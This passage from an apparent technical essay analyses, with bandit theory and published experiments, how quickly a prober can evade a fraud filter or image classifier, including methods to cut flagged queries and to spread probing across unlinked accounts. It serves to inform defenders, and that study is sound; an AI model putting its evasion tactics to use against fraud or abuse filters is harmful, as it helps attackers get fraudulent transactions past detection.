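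When the gaps between acceptance rates are unknown, worst-case regret over n attempts with K variants is of order √(Kn). Suppose the best variant's acceptance rate exceeds all the others by Δ. Identifying a poor variant takes on the order of 1/Δ² tries at a loss of Δ each, so the total loss for K variants is about K/Δ. The loss also cannot exceed Δ × n. The two limits are equal at Δ = √(K/n), where both are √(Kn). Regret is lower on either side of this value, because a smaller gap reduces the loss from each poor choice and a larger gap reduces the number of tries needed to identify poor variants.

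For ten variants and 1,000 attempts, √(Kn) is 100 acceptances and the hardest gap is about 10 percentage points. The proven minimum is a twentieth of √(Kn), or five acceptances, according to Garivier and colleagues, who trace it to Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. According to Cesa-Bianchi's *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case*, the same rate is achievable up to logarithmic factors even with no assumption about how rewards arise. The hard cases in the proof of the minimum have arms that succeed about half the time, unlike attempts against a filter that rejects nearly all fraud.

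### The first acceptance

None of these results gives the time to a first evasion. In the example, a prober who chooses at random gets a first acceptance after about 13 attempts on average, and has a 2% chance of getting none in the first 50. A prober using UCB1 starts by trying each variant once, and has a 56% chance of at least one acceptance in that round. These numbers depend on the average acceptance rate across the variants. The learning method hardly affects them, because the prober has little to learn from until the first acceptance.

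If a stricter filter lowers the best variant's acceptance rate from 30% to 10%, the number of tries implied by the Lai–Robbins rate is multiplied by 12, but the average wait for a first acceptance under random choice rises only from 13 attempts to 18.

An early acceptance is a poor guide to what to do next. If the prober chooses at random, the first acceptance comes from one of the 5% variants 60% of the time, because there are nine of them. A prober who then settled on that variant would be stuck with a bad one. The "greedy" rule, which tries each variant once and then always uses the one with the best record, makes this mistake systematically. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a baseline that is known to fail. If the filter rejects the best variant on its first try and accepts a poor one, the poor one's acceptance rate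 stays above zero and the prober never returns to the best variant. Greedy probers who break ties at random get stuck in slightly more than half of all runs, including those in which all ten first tries fail and a poor variant is the first to pass later.

The greedy prober gets its first acceptance as soon as any other prober, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts, n. Logarithmic regret describes the share of attempts wasted over a long run. A defender who wants to know how soon the first fraud will get through needs the average acceptance rate instead.

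### Finding the best variant

A prober may also want to find the best variant, for example to use it later on a larger scale. The usual measure for this is simple regret, the difference between the best variant's acceptance rate and that of the variant the prober finally chooses. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, give the example of a cosmetics company that tests several formulas before selling one and cares only about the quality of the one it sells.

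Equal testing works well for this purpose. The figures below give the chance that the best of the ten variants is accepted strictly more times than any other.

| Tries of each variant | Total attempts | Best variant alone in front |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 69% |
| 20 | 200 | 91% |
| 30 | 300 | 97% |

Identifying the best variant takes about 200 to 300 attempts, roughly 20 times as many as getting a first acceptance but far fewer than the 10,700 at which UCB1's bound starts to be informative.

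Bubeck and colleagues show that over long runs, the error of equal testing falls exponentially with the number of attempts, n, while the error of UCB1-style exploration falls no faster than a power of n. The best variant sometimes does badly at first, and a method with low cumulative regret then tests it only about ln n times, leaving few chances to correct the early estimate. For small or moderate budgets, however, Bubeck and colleagues find that methods designed for low cumulative regret can identify a better variant than methods with the faster long-run rate.

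Low cumulative regret provides some assurance that a prober can identify a good variant. If the prober chooses the variant used in a randomly selected past attempt, the expected simple regret is the cumulative regret divided by n, the number of attempts. At the Lai–Robbins rate, the prober in the example loses about 78 acceptances in 1,000 attempts, so the acceptance rate of a variant chosen this way would be about 7.8 percentage points below the best on average.

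A prober who only wants to find the best variant can do better than equal testing by dropping the weak ones along the way. Audibert and co-authors proposed a method of this kind in 2010 called Successive Rejects, which eliminates one variant at the end of each phase. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give its simple regret as being of order

exp(−c × n / (H ln K))

where c is a constant and H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the poor variants. H measures how hard the best variant is to identify. In the example it is 144, and with gaps of 10 percentage points instead of 25 it would be 900, so the prober would need about six times as many attempts for the same reliability.

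Sequential Halving drops half the variants at a time. With ten variants and 1,000 attempts, it has four stages of about 250 attempts each. The prober tries all ten variants 25 times each, the best five 50 times each, the best three 83 times each and the last two 125 times each. If the 30% variant survives to the end, the prober gets about 120 acceptances. That is fewer than the roughly 140 from UCB1 and well below the 220 or so implied by the Lai–Robbins rate, but Sequential Halving allocates attempts where they help most to separate the leading variants.

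### Filters that always give the same answer

All of this assumes that retrying a variant provides new information. If a variant is one exact attempt and the filter is deterministic, it doesn't, and a prober with ten variants needs at most nine rejections to find one that passes. UCB1 does not take this into account. Even at the maximum gap of 1, its bound allows about 60 tries of each variant that always fails. The same rough calculation as before suggests that in 1,000 attempts, a prober using UCB1 would actually try each of the nine failing variants about 11 times, or about 100 tries in total, when nine would have been enough.

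The Lai–Robbins bound gives the correct result in this case. K(0, 1) is infinite because an attempt that always passes is never rejected, so the bound requires no repeat tries. Regret can also stop growing in some noisy problems. Garivier and colleagues cite work showing that a player who knows the best arm's average reward in advance can keep regret below a fixed limit, however long the run.

A more serious problem arises when each arm is a type of attempt. Suppose the filter is deterministic and accepts 30% of the exact attempts of the best type. Regret compares the prober with someone who makes a fresh attempt of that type every time and gets 300 acceptances in 1,000 attempts. But a prober who could resubmit an accepted attempt exactly would pass every time after finding one. If that took about 13 attempts, the prober would get about 987 acceptances in 1,000, more than three times the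 benchmark. The bandit model can therefore understate the threat when exact repetition is possible and the filter does not react to it.

### More variants than attempts

A prober who can change several features independently may have far more variants than attempts. UCB1 then cannot finish its first step, which is to try every variant once. Its regret bound also contains a term for every poor variant, so the bound grows with the number of variants.

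The speed of evasion here depends on the proportion of variants that pass. If a deterministic filter accepts 1,000 of 100,000 variants, a prober who tries them in random order needs about 100 queries on average to get the first acceptance. The average is practically the same if the filter accepts 10,000 of a million variants.

Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, study the noisy version of this problem. The player only has to return a good arm, defined as one within ε of the best, and may have fewer attempts than arms. For a test case with n arms, about m of them good and the others clearly worse, the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability 1 − δ is of order

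(n / m) × (1 / ε²) × log(1/δ)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in n and m. The total number of arms matters only through n/m, the average number that the player must draw at random to find a good one.

Zhao and colleagues' method for this setting, Bracketing Sequential Halving, runs Sequential Halving on a small random sample of the arms, then on larger and larger ones. The player doesn't need to know the number of good arms or set a target accuracy beforehand. In another of their test cases, the arms' quality declines smoothly from the best. The number of attempts then doesn't depend on the number of arms, because a longer list contains proportionally more arms that are nearly as good as the best. Zhao and colleagues report that this pattern fits ratings from a cartoon caption contest. It may not fit a fraud filter, which may accept a few isolated kinds of attempt and reject everything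 near them.

Rare good variants are also harder to recognise. In the ten-variant example, a randomly chosen variant that passes on its first try has a 40% chance of being the good one, and one that passes on its first three tries has a 96% chance. If only 1% of variants are good, passing 30% of the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time, these chances fall to 6% and 69%.

For a defender, the fraction of variants that get past the filter matters more than the number. A filter that misses 10,000 variants out of a million is as hard to search at random as one that misses ten out of a thousand. In either case, blocking half of the missed variants doubles the average number of random tries needed to find one.

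### What an ordered scale is worth

A prober can do better than random search when one variant's result carries information about the others, and on an ordered scale it carries a lot. Economists study a very similar problem in posted-price selling, where a seller offers the same product to one buyer after another at a take-it-or-leave-it price and sees only whether each buyer accepts. If every buyer has the same secret valuation, the seller wants to charge just below it, much as a prober may want the largest transaction that stays below a filter's threshold.

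A refusal costs the seller the whole sale, while a price that is slightly too low costs only the difference. Halving the range every time can therefore produce too many refusals. Kleinberg and Leighton showed in 2003 that the seller's regret need only grow as log log n, far slower than log n.

The seller proceeds in rounds, raising the price in equal steps until a buyer refuses. The valuation then lies between the last accepted price and the refused one, and the next round searches that range in smaller steps. If the product is worth at most 1, the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the previous one. In the round with steps of 1/256, the range is 1/16 wide, so the seller makes at most 15 sales before reaching the top. Each sale is at most 1/16 too cheap, so the seller loses less than 1 on them in total, and the refusal that ends the round costs at most 1 more. The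 same calculation applies to every round, so the seller never loses more than 2 in any of them.

Squaring shrinks the steps very quickly. With 1,000 buyers, five rounds narrow the range to less than 1/1,000, after which the seller can keep charging the lowest price in the range and lose less than 1 in total over the remaining sales. With a billion buyers, six rounds are enough. Halving can lead to ten refusals with 1,000 buyers and 30 with a billion.

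A seller who ignored the order of the prices and treated 1,000 of them as separate arms would use up all 1,000 buyers trying each price once. The worst-case rate √(Kn) would also equal 1,000, which guarantees nothing. Using the order therefore gives a large advantage, but much of it depends on every buyer having the same valuation. If each buyer's valuation is a separate random draw, a refusal no longer rules out higher prices, and Kleinberg and Leighton found that regret then grows roughly as √n. A filter whose threshold varies from one attempt to the next would slow a prober in the same way.

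## Bandit theory for a filter that changes, delays or shuts the prober out

Regret grows logarithmically only if acceptance rates stay the same whatever the prober does, each answer arrives before the next attempt, and the prober can keep trying. A deployed filter may not meet these conditions. The table shows how fast theorists found regret to grow over n attempts when they dropped the conditions one at a time. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it is useful mainly for comparing rows.

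| Type of filter | Regret grows as | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed acceptance rates | ln n | 7 | 14 |
| A few abrupt changes | √n | 32 | 1,000 |
| A limited total amount of drift | n^(2/3) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Reacts to the last few attempts, or makes each change of variant costly | n^(2/3) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Reacts to the whole history | n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Every row except the first is a worst-case result. Whatever method the prober uses, some filter of that type makes regret grow this fast. These results limit what a method can guarantee before the prober has seen the filter. They do not show that a real filter stops a real prober, because theorists design the filters in these proofs to be as hard as possible.

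### Acceptance rates that change

When acceptance rates change, regret is measured against always using the variant that is best at that moment. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, study rates that stay constant for a while and then jump, as might happen when a defender installs a new model. They prove that if a method's regret over n attempts is R against a filter that never changes, some filter with two changes causes regret of at least order n/R, so no method can do very well in both cases. For UCB1, R is of order ln n, so regret can reach order n/ln n, or about 72,000 for a million attempts. The best compromise is regret of order √n in both cases.

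This happens because a method with low regret rarely returns to a poor variant. In the ten-variant example (one variant passes 30% of the time, the other nine 5%), a prober at the Lai–Robbins rate returns to any given poor variant about once every 200 attempts after the first 1,000, and about once every 20,000 after 100,000. If an update turns that variant into the best one, the prober may not notice for a long time.

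An update that blocks the prober's current favourite is easier to notice. A variant with a 30% acceptance rate has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being rejected 20 times in a row, so 20 straight rejections strongly suggest a change. UCB1 still reacts slowly because it averages over the variant's whole record. If an update completely blocks the best variant after a prober using UCB1 has tried it 10,000 times, roughly 5,000 of the next 8,000 attempts would still go to that variant, ignoring random variation.

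Garivier and Moulines saw the same inertia in a simulation with three arms and 10,000 attempts. One arm's success rate rose from 40% to 90% for 2,000 attempts and then fell back. UCB1 responded to the rise quickly because its estimate for that arm was still very uncertain. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the best arm, which had a steady success rate of 50%.

Two versions of UCB forget old results. Discounted UCB weights a result from k attempts ago by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. Sliding-window UCB counts only the last τ attempts. If the acceptance rates change Υ times in n attempts, the prober tries a poor variant at most on the order of √(Υn) × log n times with discounted UCB and √(Υn log n) times with sliding-window UCB. Both bounds are close to the √n limit, but choosing the best γ or τ requires knowing roughly how many attempts and changes there will be.

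Forgetting old results lowers the prober's acceptance rate if the filter doesn't change. For 1,000 attempts and one expected change, their formula gives a window of about 166 attempts. Even with an exploration bonus close to the smallest that their proof allows, the last 166 attempts in the ten-variant example would include about 12 tries of each poor variant and 58 of the best. The prober's acceptance rate would be about 14%, compared with 7.5% for random choice and 30% for the best variant.

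The number of attempts a prober can make between updates matters most to a defender. Suppose the best variant changes every 250 attempts. The Lai–Robbins rate is a long-run limit and a poor guide to so short a period. It implies about 248 tries of poor variants, which would leave almost none for the best one. A prober who knew the update dates could test each variant ten times and use the one accepted most often for the other 150 attempts. This would yield at least 40 acceptances per period on average, compared with 19 for random choice and 75 for the best variant. The prober would have to repeat the testing after every update, so total regret would grow in proportion to n.

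Filters can also change gradually. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total amount of change instead of the number of changes. From each attempt to the next, they take the largest change in any arm's success rate, and the sum of these changes must stay within a variation budget V. In the ten-variant example, an update that swaps the best variant with a poor one uses 0.25 of this budget. With K variants, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

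(K × V)^(1/3) × n^(2/3)

up to a factor that is logarithmic in K.

The exponent of 2/3 comes from a filter that changes often and by small amounts. Suppose that in each batch of B attempts, the filter gives one randomly chosen variant an advantage of about 1/√B, which is just too small to detect reliably within the batch. The prober then loses about √B acceptances per batch, or n/√B in total. Shorter batches increase this loss but use up the variation budget V faster, since n/B changes of size 1/√B add up to n/B^(3/2). Setting that sum equal to V gives batches of (n/V)^(2/3) attempts and a loss of n^(2/3) × V^(1/3). A defender can therefore make learning harder by spreading a given amount of change over many small steps than by making it all at once.

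Besbes and colleagues come close to this limit with Rexp3, which runs Exp3, a randomised bandit algorithm designed for adversarial rewards, and restarts it from scratch at fixed intervals. For 1,000 attempts and a single swap in the ten-variant example, their formula gives a restart interval of about 717 attempts, regardless of when the swap happens. In their simulations with two arms and V = 3, regret grew roughly as n^0.70, close to the predicted n^0.67. Wei and Srivastava (2021) show in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that UCB with periodic restarts, a sliding window or discounting achieves the best possible order of regret under a variation budget.

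### A filter that reacts to the prober

In the cases covered so far, the rates change regardless of what the prober does. A filter may also become stricter because of earlier attempts, and regret then needs a new definition.

Let a(x₁, …, x_t) be the probability that the filter accepts attempt t after the prober has used variants x₁ to x_t. Write X₁, X₂ and so on for the variants that the prober actually chooses. The usual definition compares them with a fixed variant y by replacing only the current choice:

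ordinary regret = max over y of E[ sum over t of a(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y) − a(X₁, …, X_t) ]

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that nobody could earn the amount in this comparison. It describes someone who secretly uses y on every attempt while the adversary reacts to a different sequence. They propose comparing the prober with someone who really does use y throughout:

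policy regret = max over y of [ sum over t of a(y, …, y) ] − E[ sum over t of a(X₁, …, X_t) ]

The two definitions agree if the filter ignores earlier attempts. If the filter reacts to them, an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by "learning how to make its competitors look bad", as Arora and colleagues put it. For example, a prober whose account is blocked has no further ordinary regret, because no other variant would pass either.

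No bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than n, the number of attempts, against an adversary with unlimited memory, as a small example shows. Suppose a prober has two variants, A and B, and the filter always accepts the first attempt. If that attempt was A, the filter rejects everything afterwards. If it was B, the filter accepts everything. A prober who starts with A half the time gets, on average, about 500 fewer acceptances in 1,000 attempts than one who always uses B. Yet ordinary regret is zero, because at every step both variants would have had the same result.

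Learning does not help, because the first choice determines all later results and the prober makes it without any information. No method avoids this problem, because with ten variants, at least one has a 10% or higher chance of being the prober's first choice. If the filter shuts the prober out for choosing that variant first, the prober loses on average about 100 acceptances in 1,000 attempts and 100,000 in a million.

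This result rules out a universal guarantee but has little bearing on ordinary fraud filters. To set the trap, the defender has to know which variant the prober is likely to try first. The filter also has to accept everything from a prober who avoids the trap, which no bank would want. A prober may still be able to learn from a filter whose reactions are more limited.

### Filters with a short memory

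One such limit is on the filter's memory, so that its response depends only on the current attempt and the m attempts before it. For example, it might apply stricter checks for a few attempts after a suspicious one. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret to this case. The algorithm picks a variant, the prober uses it τ times in a row, and the algorithm receives only the average result before picking again. At most the first m results in each batch are affected by the previous variant, and the rest show how the filter responds to consistent use of the current one.

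If R(J) is the original algorithm's regret bound for J rounds, the policy regret is at most

τ × R(n/τ) + m × n/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the second term but leave the algorithm fewer rounds to learn. If R(J) grows as √J, the best batch length is of order n^(1/3), and policy regret grows as n^(2/3). In a million attempts with batches of 100, the prober would change variants at most 9,999 times, so with m = 2 the previous variant would influence at most about 20,000 attempts, or 2% of the total.

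This result doesn't cover a permanent block, because the filter then reacts to rejections from any time in the past. A prober who can open new accounts may be able to escape this if the filter doesn't link them, because the filter's memory of the prober then starts again with each account.

Switching costs are a special case in which only the previous attempt matters. The prober incurs extra loss each time it changes variants, for example because a new variant takes work to prepare. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that if each switch adds one unit of loss, regret of order n^(2/3) is unavoidable in the worst case, even with two arms. In its construction, the losses of both arms follow the same random walk, but one arm's losses are always higher by n^(−1/3). A player who stays with one arm sees only the random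 walk and can't tell which arm is better. Switching reveals the difference, but it is so small that detecting it takes on the order of n^(2/3) switches.

Losses in this construction can drift without limit, whereas acceptance rates stay between 0 and 1. Dekel and co-authors proved the same growth rate for losses in that range, up to logarithmic factors, in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013). In *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026), Gan determined the exact growth rate, which is smaller than K^(1/3) × n^(2/3) by a factor of log^(2/3)(2 + n/K). For ten variants and a million attempts, this lowers the figure from about 21,500 to 4,200, ignoring constant factors. Gan's method gives more weight to results just before and after a switch.

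Switching costs slow learning severely only when the filter's overall strictness varies in a way that hides the differences between variants. If acceptance rates are fixed and results are independent, a method from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues keeps regret only slightly above √n with on the order of log log n switches. Sequential Halving, which tests variants in blocks, changes variant at most 19 times in 1,000 attempts in the ten-variant example.

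### When both sides learn

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that, against some adversaries, any sequence of choices with low ordinary regret has high policy regret, and vice versa.

This can happen even when the filter's response depends only on the current attempt and the one before it. Suppose the filter accepts variant B 60% of the time, and using variant A raises the current acceptance rate by 20 percentage points but lowers the next one by 50. Always using B gets 60% acceptance and always using A gets 30%, so policy regret favours B. But at every step A would have done better than B by 20 points, so ordinary regret favours A. A prober who keeps ordinary regret low must use A nearly all the time, and so gets about half the acceptances available.

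The conflict disappears in some repeated games between two players who each try to maximise their own payoff instead of the other's regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that if both players use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves has little effect, on average, on the probabilities with which it chooses its own. Exp3 meets this condition.

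If a defender adjusts the filter gradually in response to overall results, these conditions might nearly hold, and ordinary regret would then be a reasonable measure of the prober's success. Closing accounts violates the conditions, because a single rejection can reduce the acceptance rate from 30% to zero.

### Late answers

An answer may arrive only after the prober has made many more attempts. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, find that the effect of this delay depends on how rewards are generated. If acceptance rates are fixed, a late answer is as informative as an early one, so the prober loses only from the attempts made while waiting. For a version of UCB1 that uses only the answers received so far, delay adds one term to the regret bound for each poor variant, equal to the variant's shortfall Δ multiplied by the expected maximum number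 of unanswered attempts with it.

If every answer in the ten-variant example arrives 50 attempts late, the extra terms add up to at most 0.25 × 50 × 9, or about 113 acceptances. This amount does not grow with n, so it is large for a run of 1,000 attempts but very small for a run of a million.

With adversarial rewards, a late result may describe conditions that no longer hold. Joulani and colleagues therefore run several copies of a bandit algorithm in turn, so that each copy receives the result of its last attempt before it chooses again. A delay of 50 attempts requires 51 copies, each learning from only one attempt in 51. If regret without delay grows as √n, this multiplies the regret bound by √51, or about seven. They believe that delay does multiply regret when rewards are adversarial and only adds to it when rewards are stochastic, but they had no lower bounds to prove this for bandits.

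Delay affects a deterministic index more than a randomised choice. In the earlier UCB1 example, the prober preferred a variant that had passed once out of 10 to one that had passed 6 times out of 20. If no answers arrive during the next 50 attempts, neither record changes, and UCB1 uses the less-tested variant all 50 times. Thompson sampling makes new random draws for each attempt, and the less-tested variant has the higher draw about 14% of the time, so it would get about 7 of the 50 attempts. Simulations also suggest that Thompson sampling handles delay well, since it matched or beat algorithms designed for it. A deterministic rule could avoid some of UCB1's repetition by counting unanswered attempts when it computes the bonus.

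Some answers never reach the prober. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) studies online advertising, where a sale may follow a click by hours or days and the advertiser may stop watching before it happens. If no sale has been recorded, the customer may never buy or may still buy later. The advertiser can correct for this if it knows how long sales usually take. If 3 out of 100 clicks have led to a sale and 60% of sales happen within the time allowed, a reasonable estimate of the true rate is 3% divided by 0.6, or 5%. A prober could correct for late acceptances in the same way only if it knew how long the filter usually takes to decide.

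### An account that closes

All the regret rates above assume the prober can keep probing. Suppose the defender closes an account at its third rejection. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − (1 − p)³, and the average number of acceptances before closure is 3p/(1 − p). For the ten-variant example, these formulas give the following values.

| Prober's method | Chance of any acceptance | Average acceptances per account |
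| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses at random each time | 21% | 0.24 |
| Tries new variants until one passes, then keeps using it | 21% | 0.30 |
| Knows the best variant | 66% | 1.29 |

Learning within a single account helps very little, because most accounts close before anything has passed. UCB1 would need ten attempts to try every variant once, and the account would almost certainly close first. Knowing the best variant in advance increases the number of acceptances about fivefold. These figures are exact averages for one simple filter, whereas the first table gives worst-case rates.

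Ordinary regret also understates the loss in this example. Random choice makes about 3.2 attempts per account and loses 0.225 acceptances per attempt compared with the best variant, so ordinary regret is 0.73. Policy regret is 1.29 − 0.24, or about 1.04. It is higher because the best variant also allows more attempts before the account closes.

Closing accounts is much less effective against a prober who has many of them, provided that the defender does not link them. A prober who chooses variants at random needs about five accounts on average to get a first acceptance. Testing each variant 20 times takes about 62 accounts and identifies the best variant 91% of the time. The prober can then use that variant to get an average of 1.29 acceptances from each new account. To break even, a prober choosing at random needs each acceptance to be worth at least 4.1 times the price of an account, while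 one using the best variant needs only 0.78 times the price.

Theorists call the general version of this problem "bandits with knapsacks". Each attempt uses one or more limited resources, and the run ends when any of them runs out. With one resource, the prober wants the variant with the most acceptances per unit of that resource, which may not be the one with the highest acceptance rate. With several resources, a mixture of variants can beat any single one. Suppose each acceptance from one variant uses up one account and each acceptance from another uses up one dollar. A prober with 100 accounts and 100 dollars gets 100 acceptances from either variant alone but 200 from both together.

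In a survival bandit, successes can replenish the budget. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023) uses a version in which each success adds 1 to the player's budget and each failure subtracts 1. When the budget reaches zero, the player is ruined and has to stop. With a starting budget of 3, a prober who always used the 30% variant would last 7.5 attempts on average and get 2.25 acceptances. Ruin would eventually be certain, because the prober loses more than it gains on average.

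No learning method could prevent this, because if every arm leads to certain ruin when the player uses it alone, so does every strategy for choosing between them (*The Survival Bandit Problem*, 2022). If each acceptance added 3 to the budget instead of 1, a prober who knew the best variant would have about a 32% chance of never running out, but one who kept choosing at random would still face certain ruin. A prober who didn't know the best variant would therefore have to find it before the budget ran out.

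How much exploration a prober should risk also depends on how bad ruin would be. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) adds a parameter to the player's objective that sets the weight on avoiding ruin relative to earning more reward. A prober with one valuable account would set this weight high and explore cautiously, while one with hundreds of cheap accounts could accept losing most of them while learning.

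## Experiments with image and malware classifiers

Trained classifiers rarely meet the assumptions behind the theory. A neural network's accepted region is not convex, and a prober does not know how acceptance rates are spread across variants, so researchers have to measure by experiment how quickly evasion succeeds. Most measurements come from image classifiers, where the prober looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Fewer studies cover malware detectors, but these are closer to bandit theory because some use a bandit algorithm to choose the next attempt.

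### Measuring distance with labels

A decision-based attack uses only the classifier's final label, which rarely shows whether a small change to a rejected image helped. The prober can find out by measuring the distance to the decision boundary. To do this, the prober changes the image in a chosen direction, far enough that the classifier accepts it, then repeatedly halves the interval between the rejected and accepted images to find where the label flips. Ten queries locate that point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

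Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, write this distance as

f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which the classifier accepts x + λ × θ/‖θ‖

where x is the original image and θ is the direction. The label has only two values, but f(θ) usually changes gradually as the direction turns. The prober can therefore look for the direction that makes it smallest.

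Suppose the boundary is a flat surface whose nearest point is 4 units from the image. A direction at an angle φ to the shortest route meets the surface after 4/cos φ units, so a prober who starts at 60 degrees measures a distance of 8. The prober can then compare another direction with one more query, at distance 8 along that direction. At 50 degrees the boundary is 6.2 units away, so the classifier accepts the query and the prober knows the new direction is better, but at 70 degrees the boundary is 11.7 units away and the classifier rejects the query.

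Most decision-based attacks are built from these two operations, a full measurement that takes about ten queries and a comparison that takes one. Some attacks make many comparisons in random directions and average the results to estimate which way to turn. Xu and colleagues give a formula for how good such an estimate is. With q comparisons and d adjustable numbers in the image, the average squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction of steepest change is

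(1 + (2/π) × (q − 1)) / d

An image in these experiments has about 150,000 adjustable values. After 200 comparisons, the typical cosine is only about 0.03, so the estimate is more than 88 degrees off. A random guess would have a cosine of about 0.003, so the prober has learned something but needs many such steps. If the prober changes pixels in 1,000 blocks instead of individually, the same 200 comparisons give a cosine of about 0.36 with the best direction the blocks allow. Several of the faster attacks reduce the number of adjustable values in a similar way.

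### From 100,000 queries to a few dozen

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published the original decision-based attack, the Boundary Attack, in 2017. It starts from an accepted image and takes small random steps along the boundary, keeping those that bring it closer to the original image. Debenedetti and colleagues write that it needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and that later attacks reduced this by one to three orders of magnitude.

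They also ran the main attacks on the same classifier, ResNet-50, a neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An attack succeeded if it changed the label to any other, and a query counted as flagged if the original label remained. The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring the median change down to a set size. That size was a straight-line distance of 10 for the l2 attacks, and for the l∞ attacks it was a largest change to any pixel value of 8/255 of its range.

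| Attack | Measure of change | Queries | Flagged queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack (2017) | l2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| OPT (2018) | l2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Sign-OPT (2019) | l2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump (2020) | l2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump (2020) | l∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS (2020) | l∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Only part of the fall from 100,000 queries to 328 therefore comes from better methods, because the targets differ. HopSkipJump needs 2.6 times fewer queries than the Boundary Attack for the same l2 target, and RayS needs 11 times fewer than HopSkipJump for the same l∞ target. RayS changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, and searches by flipping the sign of the change across whole rectangles at once, so it has far fewer directions to consider.

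Xu and colleagues recently reduced query counts further by using momentum, a technique from numerical optimisation in which each step also uses the trend of earlier steps. They report better query efficiency than 13 other attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. A second version also uses other image models that the prober already has, so part of any advantage comes from prior knowledge.

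*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for a range of query budgets. The attacks targeted ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images and could change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range. In the table below, ADBA is a later refinement of RayS, and the last column shows the version of the paper's own attack that adapts to each image.

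| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 97.5% | 99% | 100% |

With a budget of 3,000 queries, the median successful attack took 39, compared with 252 for RayS. Because the test used only 200 images, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance, but the lead at 50 queries is far too large to be explained that way.

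Another version of the attack, which uses the same settings for every image, succeeded on 20.5% of images within five queries. Five accept-or-reject answers can form only 32 different sequences, far too few to identify a direction in a space of 150,000 dimensions, so most of the information must have come from elsewhere. The attack chooses its first direction without any queries, using the image's frequency patterns and general knowledge of which patterns image classifiers are sensitive to. Liu and colleagues also chose the fixed settings that gave the best average success rate, an advantage that a prober facing an unfamiliar filter would lack.

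Their second target was a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the test images were photographs of everyday objects from a collection called ObjectNet. With the same limit on changes, the adaptive attack succeeded on 39.5% of images within 50 queries and 78.5% within 1,000, but reached 100% only with a budget of 40,000. At that budget the median was 103 queries and the mean was 1,555, so the median alone is a poor guide to how many queries the hard images need. A prober with many interchangeable images could drop the hard ones and do about as well as the median, but one who needs a particular image to pass may need thousands of queries.

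Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services. Their successful attacks typically took 10 to 20 queries, while ADBA needed tens or hundreds. These services label whatever a customer submits and have no reason to treat an unwelcome label as a sign of abuse, so the test provides little evidence about a filter that punishes rejections.

### When rejections cost more

In every attack that Debenedetti and colleagues measured, at least half of the queries were flagged. Their formula for scoring attacks adds a base penalty for every query and an extra penalty for each flagged one, so these attacks would score badly against a filter that penalises rejected queries. They therefore redesigned the attacks to use fewer flagged queries, even if this required more queries overall.

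The reduction in rejections comes from the distance measurements. A prober who repeatedly halves the interval between an accepted image and a rejected one gets about five rejections per measurement, while one who moves from the accepted image towards the rejected one in small steps gets only one. Both methods yield ten bits of information per measurement, so the prober learns about two bits per rejection by halving and ten by stepping.

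Comparisons between directions are harder to improve, because about half of them are flagged and a prober who could predict which ones would not need to make them. The benefit of stepping therefore depends on how an attack divides its queries between measurements and comparisons. OPT uses 98% of its queries for measurements, and stepping reduces its flagged queries from 4,975 to 686, a factor of 7.3. HopSkipJump uses 93% for comparisons. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced these with OPT's measurements, which reduced its flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, depending on the task. The Boundary Attack makes only comparisons, so stepping can't reduce its flagged queries.

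These savings can require many more unflagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues report an increase of 350 to 1,400 times for the modified HopSkipJump. Their detailed ImageNet results show an increase of 1,419 times for HopSkipJump and 352 times for OPT, so the range probably covers more than one attack.

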